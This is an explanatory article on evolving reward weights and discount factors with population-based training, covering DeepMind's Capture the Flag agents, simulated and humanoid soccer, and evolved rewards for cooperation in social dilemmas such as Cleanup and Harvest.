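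When rewards have equal weights, discounting favours the ones that come sooner. If an agent needs 20 seconds to carry the flag home after picking it up, the capture is 300 steps away and its reward is worth about 5% as much as the reward for the pick-up. The pick-up reward is useful early in training, because the agent receives it long before it can complete a capture. But discounting also gives the agent little reason to carry the flag home unless the weight on captures is much larger. The outer loop could change the weights but not the discount factor. DeepMind's later soccer agents had a separate discount for each reward.

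Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, a post on DeepMind's website, that the agents learn from a single signal per match, whether their team won, but this describes only the outer loop. The inner loop learned from events that Quake's designers had chosen to score, and DeepMind's researchers had chosen whether each event earned a reward or a penalty. The outer loop could not revise either choice. Each mutation multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so a penalty could shrink or grow but never become a reward. The weights also did not depend on the score or the time left, so tagging an opponent earned the same reward whether the team was ahead by five captures or behind.

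### One round of copying

DeepMind trained 30 agents at the same time, each for about 450,000 games. For each game, the system picked one agent at random, then three others, favouring those of similar skill. An agent that the first would beat two times in three was about 61% as likely to be picked as one of equal skill. This kept most results uncertain, and therefore informative, and gave each agent a range of partners.

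The system measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues extended them to teams by adding up the ratings of the members:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two team totals. From time to time the system compared an agent with another one from the population, as follows:

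1. It estimated the chance that two copies of one agent would beat two copies of the other.
2. If the difference was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one, reward weights included.
3. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. One setting, which controls how often the slower part of the agent's memory updates, was instead drawn afresh from the range 5 to 19.
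4. The agent kept its new values for at least 1,000 games before it could change them again.

Suppose the two agents have ratings of 1,400 and 1,300. The team totals differ by 200 points, so two copies of the stronger agent should win about 76% of their games against two copies of the weaker one. Such games never took place in training, because the system always chose four different agents. The estimate therefore assumes that skills add up, and an agent that plays well only with a certain kind of partner could get a misleading score.

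The 2018 preprint is unclear about how large the difference had to be. The more sensible reading is that the better agent needs an estimated 70% chance of winning before the other copies it, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 rating points when each team is two copies of one agent. Read literally, the preprint has an agent copy the other when its own estimated chance of winning is below 70%, which would make equal agents copy each other and even make an agent copy a slightly worse one. But in the same sentence, the copying agent is described as the losing one and the model it copies as the better one.

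The mutations are small and infrequent. When an agent copies another's 13 weights, about half the time none of them changes. Doubling a weight takes about four upward mutations, since three multiply it by 1.73 and four by 2.07. With 450,000 games of training and at least 1,000 between changes, an agent has at most about 450 chances to mutate, which gives around 22 mutations for each weight. If 14 of the 22 go up and 8 go down, the weight ends at a little over twice its starting value. If mutations were equally likely to go up or down, at least 14 of the 22 would go up about one time in seven, so a doubled weight alone isn't strong evidence of selection.

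When other agents copy an agent that wins because of a better network, they also copy all its reward weights, including any that did not help it win. Biologists call the equivalent effect in genes hitchhiking.

### How the weights moved

Jaderberg and colleagues tracked the relative size of three of the 13 weights. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled.

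This fits how the task changes as agents improve. At first, the agent has to learn that flags matter, and a reward for touching one teaches it that quickly. Once it captures flags routinely, the extra reward for picking them up adds little. By then its opponents also capture flags routinely, so stopping them affects the result more.

The researchers also looked at how the agents played. They cut games into two-second pieces, described each piece by features such as the player's room and the state of the flags, and had a program sort the pieces into 32 groups of similar behaviour. Three of the groups were easy to recognize:

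- In *opponent base camping*, the agent waits in the other team's base for the flag to reappear. Agents learned this early in training.
- *Teammate following* became very common in the middle of training and then mostly disappeared.
- *Home base defence* became more common again toward the end.

Jaderberg and colleagues note that the return of home-base defence is in line with the larger penalty for opponents' captures. The connection is plausible because an agent with a larger penalty gains more by guarding its flag, but the evidence is only a correlation in time. The agents' opponents, networks and other settings were changing over the same period, and stronger attackers could make defence more worthwhile without any change in the weights. The researchers could have tested this by freezing the penalty at its early value and checking whether defence still returned, but none of the agents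 in their comparison trained that way.

In DeepMind's 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline in teammate following to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. Two players who stay together can protect a flag carrier, but they leave their base unguarded. None of the 13 scored events rewards or penalises following a teammate, so the outer loop could influence this behaviour only through its effect on those events.

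The FTW agents behaved most like the human players in the study after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. This was soon after they passed the rating of strong human players, at about 180,000 games.

### What the evolved reward added

The FTW agent combined several new ideas, so its overall success doesn't show how much the evolved reward contributed. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler versions, adding the ideas back almost one at a time:

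- *Self-play*: an agent that plays with and against copies of itself and gets a reward only for the result.
- *Self-play with Quake points*: the same agent, with the default points as its reward.
- *PBT with Quake points*: a population of 30 agents that still learn from the default points, while PBT tunes their other settings.
- *FTW without temporal hierarchy*: the same population, with the evolved weights in place of the Quake points.
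- *FTW*: the complete agent, which adds a second, slower memory network that updates only every few steps. This is the temporal hierarchy.

PBT with Quake points and FTW without temporal hierarchy differ only in their reward, so comparing them gives the best estimate of the evolved reward's contribution. The researchers had both play *fetch*, a version of the game where two copies of an agent, with no opponents, collect as many flags as they can. They averaged the results over 10,000 matches on maps the agents hadn't seen.

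| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted Quake bots | 14 |
| Self-play with Quake points | 9 |
| PBT with Quake points | 14 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | 23 |
| FTW | 37 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy, trained only on fetch | 30 |
| FTW, trained only on fetch | 44 |

The population raised the score from 9 to 14, the evolved reward then raised it to 23, and the slower memory raised it to 37. The evolved reward's gain of about 64% is large, but the other two gains are similar in proportion.

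Fetch measures how well two agents navigate and divide the work. Without opponents, there is nobody to tag and no capture to prevent, so the two weights that doubled during training do not count toward the score. The test could understate how much the evolved reward helps an agent in a real match, or overstate it if better navigation matters less when opponents interfere.

A match against opponents would be a more direct test, since the outer loop selected for winning. In the Elo curves in DeepMind's post by Jaderberg and colleagues, the complete agent climbs to nearly 1,600. Self-play with Quake points levels off below strong human players, and self-play on match results alone stays near a random agent's level, about 500. This confirms that agents need some reward denser than the match result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved weights, because the complete agent also had the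 population and the slower memory. The preprint also plots ratings and win probabilities for the intermediate versions, and Jaderberg and colleagues conclude from them that the combination of components performs best.

The Quake points are also a fairly weak baseline for the evolved reward. Quake's designers made them to keep score for human players, and nobody adjusted them to help a learning algorithm. A careful engineer would probably have added a penalty for conceding a capture, one of the weights that the outer loop increased. The experiment shows that evolving 13 weights works better than using the game's own points, but it doesn't compare the evolved reward with one that a person tuned using the same amount of computing time.

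### Matches against people

DeepMind invited 40 people with experience of first-person games to play in five tournaments of eight people each. Each person played two practice games against scripted bots and then seven games in random teams. Their teammates and opponents were people, FTW agents or FTW agents without temporal hierarchy. The participants didn't know which of the other players were agents and weren't allowed to talk to one another.

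Synced (2019), a technology news site, gives the final ratings as 1,600 for the agents, 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. The strong group was the best fifth of the participants, or eight people. By the team formula, two agents should beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. In the tournament, a pair of humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of FTW agents. A human beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and those mixed teams won 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates.

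These agents had advantages unrelated to their rewards. They fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their attempts hit, compared with 48% for humans. Humans had a sharper picture and finer controls, and they made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents. Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled some of the agents' tags at random to bring their accuracy down to roughly the human level. The agents still beat a team of mid-level bots about 90% of the time, and they still won more often than humans did.

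For the 2019 version, the researchers trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as humans but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often, so their advantage did not come from quick shooting.

In another study, two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, tried to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of FTW agents. On one complex map that the agents had not seen in training, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had played exploratory games to learn and map the agents' preferred routes, then coordinated their attacks to avoid them. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, they found no reliable strategy. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.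 Against the delayed agents, they won 30%.

Ross, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, points out that the testers' success on the fixed map appeared in a supplementary document, not in the Science paper itself. That success matters for the outer loop as well as for the comparison with people. The population's fitness came from games on changing maps against other agents trained the same way. No opponent in training could spend hours studying one layout, so predictable routes did an agent little harm, and there was no selection pressure against them. The agents' reward table also had no entry for predictability, although a reinforcement learner can learn to vary its routes without one if being predictable loses it flags.

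The results from games with humans are for the complete agent. DeepMind did not publish a human tournament comparing agents that differed only in whether their reward weights had evolved.

### Greedy selection and lost diversity

Jaderberg and colleagues list three limits of their method: PBT selects greedily, diversity in the population is hard to maintain, and the reinforcement-learning updates are noisy because it's difficult to tell which actions led to which rewards.

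Greedy selection is a risk because the protected period of 1,000 games is only about 0.2% of training. For example, a larger penalty for opponents' captures might make an agent hang back and lose more games at first, but defend much better after 20,000 games. That agent would probably fall behind, copy a rival and lose the new reward weight long before its defence improved.

Copying also makes the agents more alike. Each copy replaces one of the 30 networks and its reward table with a near-duplicate of another agent's. After enough copying, all 30 agents can descend from a single ancestor, with reward weights that differ only by a few steps of 20%. The outer loop then has few different rewards left to compare.

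Losing diversity does further harm in this game because the agents are one another's teammates and opponents. If they all come to play in a similar way, an agent can earn a high rating by exploiting that one style without ever facing the styles that would defeat it. The population then contains a narrower set of rewards and tests each one less thoroughly.

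## Simulated soccer: evolving reward weights and time horizons

In Capture the Flag, DeepMind's outer loop could change the size of each reward, but all 13 rewards shared one discount factor. A reward that teaches a beginner to move and a reward for scoring may need very different time horizons. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play simplified two-against-two soccer. They gave each reward its own discount factor and used population-based training (PBT) to tune the discount factors along with the reward weights.

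### The game and its four rewards

Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning hard enough to hit the ball with an arm. Players pass through one another, so there are no fouls. They choose a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match lasts up to 45 seconds, or 900 steps, and ends as soon as one team scores.

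| Reward | What the player receives |
|---|---|
| Scoring | a reward when its team scores |
| Conceding | a penalty when the opponents score |
| Velocity to the ball | its own speed toward the ball, or 0 when it moves away |
| Velocity of the ball to the goal | the ball's speed toward the centre of the opponents' goal |

The last two are shaping rewards. The reward for the ball's speed toward the goal is negative when the ball moves away, so gains and losses roughly cancel, much as in potential-based shaping. The chase reward never goes negative, so a player can back off and run at the ball again for more reward, like the dithering agent in the corridor.

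Neither reward involves the teammate. Liu and colleagues consider it hard to design shaping rewards that produce cooperation, so they chose simple individual ones to help agents explore early in training. They expected these rewards to cause degenerate behaviour if badly scaled, so they had the outer loop set the scaling.

### A weight and a discount for each reward

The inner loop maximizes

J = E[ Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

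where j runs over the four rewards, αⱼ is the weight of reward j and γⱼ is its discount. If all the γⱼ are equal, this is the usual discounted return of a weighted sum of rewards.

A hypothetical example shows why the discounts matter. Suppose a player can collect an average reward of 0.01 per step by chasing the ball, a goal is worth 1, and the player could score after ten seconds, or 200 steps. Scoring ends the match, so the player stops collecting rewards for chasing.

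| Discount on chasing | Discount on scoring | Return from chasing all match | Return from scoring after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 5.94 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

With a long horizon for both rewards, the player does better by never scoring. With a short horizon for both, the goal adds less than a billionth to the return, so the player has little reason to score. With a short horizon for chasing and a long one for goals, scoring is clearly best, and a beginner can still learn from the chase reward which way to run. Liu and colleagues add that short-horizon shaping rewards should make values easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to predict those rewards far ahead.

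### Selection among 32 agents

The population had 32 agents. For each match, the system drew four of them at random, whatever their skill, so every agent met a range of teammates and opponents. It updated their Elo ratings after the match, using the average rating of each team, and used the ratings as the fitness. Replacement worked as follows:

1. Once an agent had trained for 2 billion steps, and then at most once every 400 million steps, the system compared it with another agent picked at random.
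2. If the agent's expected win rate against the other was below 0.47, it copied the other's network.
3. For each setting, including the reward weights and discounts, it took the other agent's value with probability one half and otherwise kept its own.
4. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing by 20%.

A win rate of 0.47 corresponds to a gap of only 21 Elo points. Because results in this game are noisy, Liu and colleagues updated the ratings slowly and added the waiting periods to keep the population diverse.

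The third step makes it easier to tell good rewards from good networks. A Capture the Flag agent that copied a stronger agent took all of that agent's reward weights, useful or not. In the soccer work, a useless weight is copied only half the time. The disadvantage is that the copied network continues training on a mixture of rewards that neither agent had used before.

Mutation is slow on this schedule. Over 50 billion steps, an agent gets about 120 chances to copy, so each setting mutates at most about 12 times on average. Twelve successive 20% cuts would reduce a weight to 7% of its starting value. Changes early in training probably come mostly from selection among the agents' initial values.

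### How the weights and horizons moved

In the versions with a single discount, PBT raised it during training, so the agents gave more weight to distant rewards. With a separate discount for each reward, the horizons grew longer for scoring, conceding and the ball's speed toward the goal. The horizon for the chase reward became shorter soon after the agents had learned basic movement.

The weight on the chase reward also fell quickly relative to the others. Early in training, the penalty for conceding fell toward zero while the scoring reward kept its weight. The penalty rose again toward the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to score first and to defend later. In the Capture the Flag population, the penalty for opponents' captures similarly grew during training.

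It's less certain that these particular curves would reappear in a new run. Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with three random seeds, using agents without memory. They single out two settings as evolving consistently, the learning rate of the value network and the bonus for random behaviour. They argue that settings that matter little should drift, because selection then acts on something else. They don't claim that the reward weights evolved consistently too.

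### From chasing the ball to passing it

The agents' behaviour changed as the rewards did. At first both players on a team ran straight at the ball, which maximized their chase reward, and they spent less of their time at least 5 metres apart. Later they ran at the ball less directly and spread out again. The total number of passes stayed flat throughout training, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance.

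Liu and colleagues also measured what the agents were reacting to by moving one object at a time to ten other positions and recording how much the agent's choice of action changed. The ball's position mattered most, and its influence peaked early. From about 5 billion steps, the other players' positions mattered increasingly, and the teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's.

A probe task tested passing directly. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the centre, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. Liu and colleagues ran 100 episodes of each setup and counted the passes and interceptions in the first five seconds:

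| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | right | 56 | 27 |

The younger agent always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. Its 31 passes to the right could have been failed dribbles that ended at a teammate's feet, since any two consecutive kicks by teammates count as a pass. The older agent chose its direction based on where its teammate stood, and sometimes the teammate passed the ball back.

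The agents receive no reward for passing, so the passing must come from their pursuit of goals or from selection on match results. It is unclear how much of it depends on the evolving weights, because every agent trained with shaping rewards also had evolving weights, and Liu and colleagues report no version with fixed weights. Goals also become more frequent as players improve, so the scoring reward would have become more important even with constant weights.

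In the paper that introduced PBT, Jaderberg and colleagues compared full PBT with training that used only the settings PBT had reached at the end. On a set of 3D tasks, they found that PBT helped more by changing settings during training than by finding good final values. An equivalent test of the reward weights would help here, but the soccer experiments don't include one.

### Rating agents that beat each other in a circle

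An Elo rating depends on which opponents are in the pool. If three rock-paper-scissors players each always choose a different move, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. If a second player who always chooses scissors joins, the rock player beats two of three opponents and rises in the ratings without having improved.

Nash averaging removes this effect. It treats a table of results for every pair of agents as a game in which two people each choose a mixture of agents. It finds a mixture that no opponent can exploit and scores each agent against it. In the example, the mixture gives one third each to rock, paper and scissors, with the two scissors players sharing their third. Rock's score therefore stays even however many scissors players join.

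Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to choose opponents for testing, since there were no scripted bots or human players for their game. They took ten teams from earlier, diverse training schemes and played a million matches among them. The Nash mixture contained just three teams:

- Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B.
- Team B won or drew 71.1% against C.
- Team C won or drew 65.3% against A.

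Elo ranked B first and A fifth, which would suggest that B beats A about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues then scored each new agent by its average goal difference against the three teams, weighting each team by its share of the mixture.

On this measure, the agent with separate discounts learned faster but ended with a lower goal difference than an agent with the same kind of networks and one discount for all rewards. The agent with separate discounts reached a goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps, while the single-discount agent needed 35 billion.

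Results were more favourable in a tournament between the best teams from five populations, where an agent with separate discounts had the highest Elo rating. Liu and colleagues conclude that their training population was less diverse than the test teams. PBT selected agents on their ratings within the training population, so it could favour rewards that help against that population but not against unfamiliar teams.

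The single-discount agent that finished higher against the test teams didn't play in the tournament, but a version of it with no memory in its policy network did. That version seems to have done even better against the test teams. In the tournament, it still rated below an agent that differed only in having a separate discount and value estimate for each reward. Because that agent had both changes, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. The Nash result is also limited because it rests on only three opponents.

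### Humanoid football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, used the same kind of outer loop for players with humanoid bodies, each with 56 joints to control. An untrained body like this can't stand up, let alone chase a ball, so they divided the training into three stages:

1. *Movement.* Separate policies learned to imitate short clips from about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion capture of human footballers. The researchers compressed these policies into a single controller and then kept it fixed.
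2. *Drills.* For each of four drills (following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target), a population learned by reinforcement learning with PBT and shaping rewards. The fitness was the drill's own objective. In the kicking drill, for example, it measured how close the ball came to the target, while the shaping rewards paid for running at the ball and moving it toward the target.
3. *Football.* A population of 16 played full two-against-two matches, again with PBT and shaping rewards. The training objective also penalized players for straying too far from a mixture of the behaviours learned in the drills.

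The football stage used the four rewards from 2019, except that the chase reward now went only to the teammate closer to the ball. In the earlier game, both players could earn it at once, and the outer loop could reduce the resulting crowding only by shrinking the reward's weight. The new, hand-designed rule removes the direct incentive for both to chase.

The selection rule also changed. A player's fitness was now its expected result against the Nash mixture of its own population, so beating several near-copies of the same weak player no longer raised it. The system replaced the player with the lowest fitness with a copy of one picked at random, which is weaker selection than always copying the best. Each team consisted of two copies of one player.

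Each reward kept its own discount, and Liu and colleagues mention a theoretical drawback of this in a footnote. With a single discount, an agent that has correct value estimates and always takes the highest-valued action gets a policy at least as good as its current one, but this isn't guaranteed with several discounts. A short-horizon reward ten steps away counts for little now but a lot when the agent gets there, so the agent's ranking of two plans can reverse on the way.

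Training took six weeks of real time. The players went through similar phases. During the first day, they learned to run, get up and keep the ball, and both teammates crowded around it. After about five hours, moving the ball changed a player's actions 40 times as much as moving its teammate. By the end, the ratio was below five. When one teammate was within 2 metres of the ball, the other was usually farther away. About 6% of touches were passes, and roughly 40% of these travelled more than 10 metres. In the probe task, the passer kicked toward its teammate's side 60% of the time, modestly above chance.

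### Where the larger search failed

The researchers compared the standard method with three variations, training three populations of 16 for each. Without the two dense shaping rewards, players learned to score but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. Without the drills, two of the three populations crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. The third learned to run, but its players fell onto the ball and hit it with their hands.

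The outer loop didn't correct the rolling in the two populations where it occurred. Fitness was relative to the rest of the population, so a rolling player among other rolling players could still win half its games. At least one player would have to discover a better way of moving before selection could act against rolling.

The remaining variation added two rewards meant to encourage teamwork. One rewarded a player for kicking the ball toward its teammate, and the other rewarded the team for spreading out to control more of the pitch. These players moved and handled the ball about as well as the standard ones but performed worse overall, and the ball's average velocity toward the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. Kicking to a teammate often means not kicking toward the goal, and Liu and colleagues suggest that balancing such conflicting incentives hurt performance.

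A perfect outer loop would have avoided this loss, because it could have shrunk the weights of the two new rewards until they no longer mattered, leaving the standard agent. The added rewards may make learning harder, but the lower score means the search also failed to find a better combination that was available. Liu and colleagues write that PBT appeared to struggle with the larger set of settings, and that the population of 16 may have been too small.

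In the standard football objective, the outer loop sets 13 numbers: four reward weights, four discounts, four shares for the drill behaviours and the strength of the penalty for leaving them. If each new reward brought a weight and a discount, the total rose to 17, not counting learning rates and similar settings. Each comparison between two players shows only which is fitter, so selection acts on all the numbers together. With more numbers, selection on each is weaker, and more harmful values can spread along with good ones. Eureka, which searches a much larger space of rewards, uses a language model instead of random mutation to propose changes.

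Other work gives mixed evidence on whether a population of 16 is too small. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, populations of 10 or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, and performance improved as populations grew. *Simultaneous Training of First- and Second-Order Optimizers in Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports clear gains from four agents to eight but only marginal ones from eight to sixteen. That experiment tuned a few settings, such as learning rates and batch size, and no reward weights, so it is weak evidence about a search over 17 or more numbers. The increase from 13 to 17 is also fairly small, so if it overwhelmed the outer loop, the standard method was probably already close to its limit. Training the six-reward version with a larger population, or with the new rewards' weights fixed at low values, would test the explanation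 directly, but the 2021 study did neither.

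## Evolving rewards that make agents cooperate

In Capture the Flag and soccer, teammates win or lose together, so selection on match results also favours rewards that make an agent useful to its team. Many situations have no such teams. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by free-riding on the efforts of others, but all are worse off if everyone does. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used DeepMind's Capture the Flag training system to test whether an outer loop could evolve rewards that lead agents to cooperate in such a dilemma.

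### Cleanup and Harvest

The experiments used two games, each with five players on a grid. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. As the waste increases, the apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Each episode starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so someone has to clean first. Cleaning gives no reward and takes the player away from the apples. A player does best when the others clean, but if nobody does, no apples grow.

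In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch with none left never recovers. A player who spares the last apple in a patch gives up a point, and a rival may take it anyway.

Players can also tag one another. Tagging costs the tagger 1 and the target 50, so players have a way to punish free-riders.

### A policy that learns and a reward that evolves

Each agent has a policy network, which learns from experience, and a reward network, which only evolution changes. The training reward for player i is

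rᵢ = (apples and tagging penalties) + u(fᵢ)

and the reward network computes the second term:

u(f) = vᵀ · ReLU(Wᵀf + b)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network has only two hidden units, so W, b and v contain 14 numbers in total.

In the *retrospective* version, each number in f is a fading total of the apples and penalties a player has recently received:

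eₜ = 0.975 eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

An apple's weight in this total falls by half after about 27 steps. If the network gives a positive output for other players' totals, an agent that cleans gets some reward soon after the others start eating. The fading total also allows for players collecting apples at different times. In the *prospective* version, f contains each player's estimate of its own future reward instead.

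Wang and colleagues trained 50 policies with PBT. Fitness was a moving average of the apples and penalties per episode, excluding the reward network's output. Each mutation raised or lowered a parameter of the reward network by 0.1, so the parameter could change sign, unlike a Capture the Flag weight. The outer loop could therefore turn a reward for other players' success into a penalty.

The researchers varied how they assigned and selected the reward networks:

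- *Individual*: each agent has its own reward network, and selection acts on that agent's own score.
- *Shared*: reward networks form a separate population. In each episode, all five players receive the same one, drawn at random, while their policies differ. Selection on policies uses each player's own score, and selection on reward networks uses the total score of the five.

They also varied who played with whom. Random matching could put any five agents together, while assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the system ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode, and in Harvest, by how far their scores had fallen below their group's average.

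### Which versions cooperated

The table gives the results for the retrospective version, measured by the total score of all five players.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | about 400 |
| None | Assortative | no better | no better |
| Individual | Random | no better | moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | very high | very high |
| Shared | Random | as high as with assortative matching | as high as with assortative matching |

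In Harvest, the group scores 400 when everyone collects apples as quickly as possible and the patches die. Wang and colleagues' learning curves show higher scores, which match those from an earlier hand-designed reward.

Assortative matching didn't help agents that had no reward network. An agent that cleans gets more cooperative partners in later episodes, but it probably can't learn that connection because it only looks ahead within an episode. Individual reward networks didn't solve the problem under random matching either, and in Harvest, agents with individual networks tagged each other more than agents with a shared retrospective network did.

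The prospective version usually did worse and was less stable. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents must learn to predict their own rewards before those predictions can help other agents.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) introduced the hand-designed reward, which penalizes an agent for earning either more or less than others. The penalty for earning more worked best in dilemmas like Cleanup, where players must contribute, but delaying it removed its benefit. The penalty for earning less worked best in dilemmas like Harvest, because agents with that penalty punished players who took too much.

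The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended near zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from over-harvesting.

The earlier researchers had found the coefficients of the hand-designed reward by grid search. Evolution made that search unnecessary, but it did not do better, and people still chose the network's inputs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents know exactly what every other agent earns, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

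Hand-designed rewards have also improved since. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for other players' rewards with a concern for equality. For two players with equal weights, one form of their function is

u = (0.5√R₁ + 0.5√R₂)²

where R₁ and R₂ are the players' returns. Returns of 5 and 5 give a value of 5, while 10 and 0 give only 2.5. Agents trained this way earned more in total and shared it more equally than agents with the inequity-aversion reward, in both games. Wei and colleagues did not test an evolved reward, so it's unknown which would win.

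According to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), a drawback of giving every player the same reward is that some agents stop collecting for themselves and do all the public work, whoever else is in the group. If 20 of the 50 policies always cleaned and the other 30 never did, about 7% of random groups would have no cleaner and earn nothing, while other groups would have more cleaners than they needed. Wang and colleagues found that equality in Cleanup was unstable and generally lower than in Harvest, even when the total score was high, which would fit such a division of labour.

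### Why selection on individual score removes a generous reward

A game between two players shows why individual reward networks fail under random matching. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 3. Each player's payoff is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Suppose some agents inherit a selfish training reward, equal to their own payoff. Cooperating always lowers this reward by 1, so they learn to defect. Others inherit a generous reward, equal to their own payoff plus their partner's. Cooperating always raises this reward by 2, because it adds 3 to their partner's payoff and takes 1 from their own, so they learn to cooperate.

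Fitness counts only an agent's own payoff. If a share p of the population is generous and agents meet at random, a generous agent has an average fitness of 3p − 1 and a selfish agent has 3p. The selfish agent is ahead by 1 whatever p is, so selection keeps replacing generous rewards with selfish ones, even though average fitness falls from 2 to 0.

| How agents meet and what selection scores | Fitness of generous reward | Fitness of selfish reward | Which spreads |
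|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, own payoff, 80% generous | 1.4 | 2.4 | selfish |
| Random pairs, own payoff, 20% generous | −0.4 | 0.6 | selfish |
| Like always meets like, own payoff | 2 | 0 | generous |
| Both players share a reward network, total payoff | 4 | 0 | generous |

The generous reward can spread even when sorting is imperfect. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. The generous reward's advantage is then 3r − 1, so it spreads whenever r is above one third. With a general benefit b and cost c, it spreads when rb > c.

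*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes a more general result that Alger and Weibull proved. They consider people who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Evolution leads to a weight that matches how strongly similar people tend to meet, so the weight is zero when people meet at random.

The condition c < rb has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, in which r is the relatedness between two animals. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put relatedness directly into the training reward. Each agent has a string of genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they share. The experiment put 64 agents in one network, one for each combination of six two-valued genes. Agents could recognize each opponent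 but couldn't see its genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose shared fraction was above c/b, whereas with ordinary rewards they always defected. With the payoffs above, an agent would cooperate with opponents that shared at least three of its six genes. The genes never evolved, so the experiment doesn't show that selection would produce such a reward.

Relatives can also end up together without any matching system. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents evolved to feed their own offspring, more because the offspring tended to stay nearby than because the parents could recognize them. The simulation evolved the agents' networks, not a reward for them to learn from.

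Giving every agent in a group the same reward network achieves the same result without sorting. A selfish network then can't outcompete a generous one within the group, so networks compete only through the total scores of different groups. In Wang and colleagues' system, policies are still selected on individual scores, which favours free-riders. This effect is probably limited because copied policies keep learning from the shared network's rewards, which can teach them to cooperate again.

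The designer still chooses what counts as a good group outcome. Wang and colleagues used the sum of scores, so two players cleaning for three others is as good as five taking turns if the total number of apples is the same. This choice can change how the agents cooperate. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent searches for programs that cooperate in social dilemmas. Different welfare objectives led to qualitatively different behaviour, including one solution with fixed roles.

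### Partners who can respond

The generous agents in the payoff example cooperate with everyone, including those who exploit them. Selection on individual score works less strongly against rewards that make cooperation conditional.

*Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2017) models randomly paired agents that repeatedly play the same kind of game with one partner. Each agent inherits an internal reward for each of the four possible outcomes and learns from these rewards, but its fitness depends on its real payoffs. A reward that is positive only when the agent cooperates lost to every rival in direct competition. Rewards that value mutual cooperation but penalize being exploited tended to be stable.

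One such reward has the same signs as the real payoffs. Agents with it can learn to cooperate with each other and to defect against a partner that always defects. They can invade a population of defectors because they earn as much against defectors as defectors do and sometimes earn more with each other. They can learn to cooperate because the learning rule strengthens an action more when the agent takes it more often and when its payoff is higher. Two agents that happen to cooperate early can therefore lock into cooperation, even though each would get a higher payoff by defecting.

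In simulations where all four reward values could evolve, cooperation became more common as its benefit grew relative to its cost. Still, at every benefit-to-cost ratio, populations spent about 15–20% of the time with purely selfish rewards. When Dridi and Akçay cut the game from 150 rounds to 10, selfish rewards became the most common kind, because agents had too little time to learn how to treat different partners.

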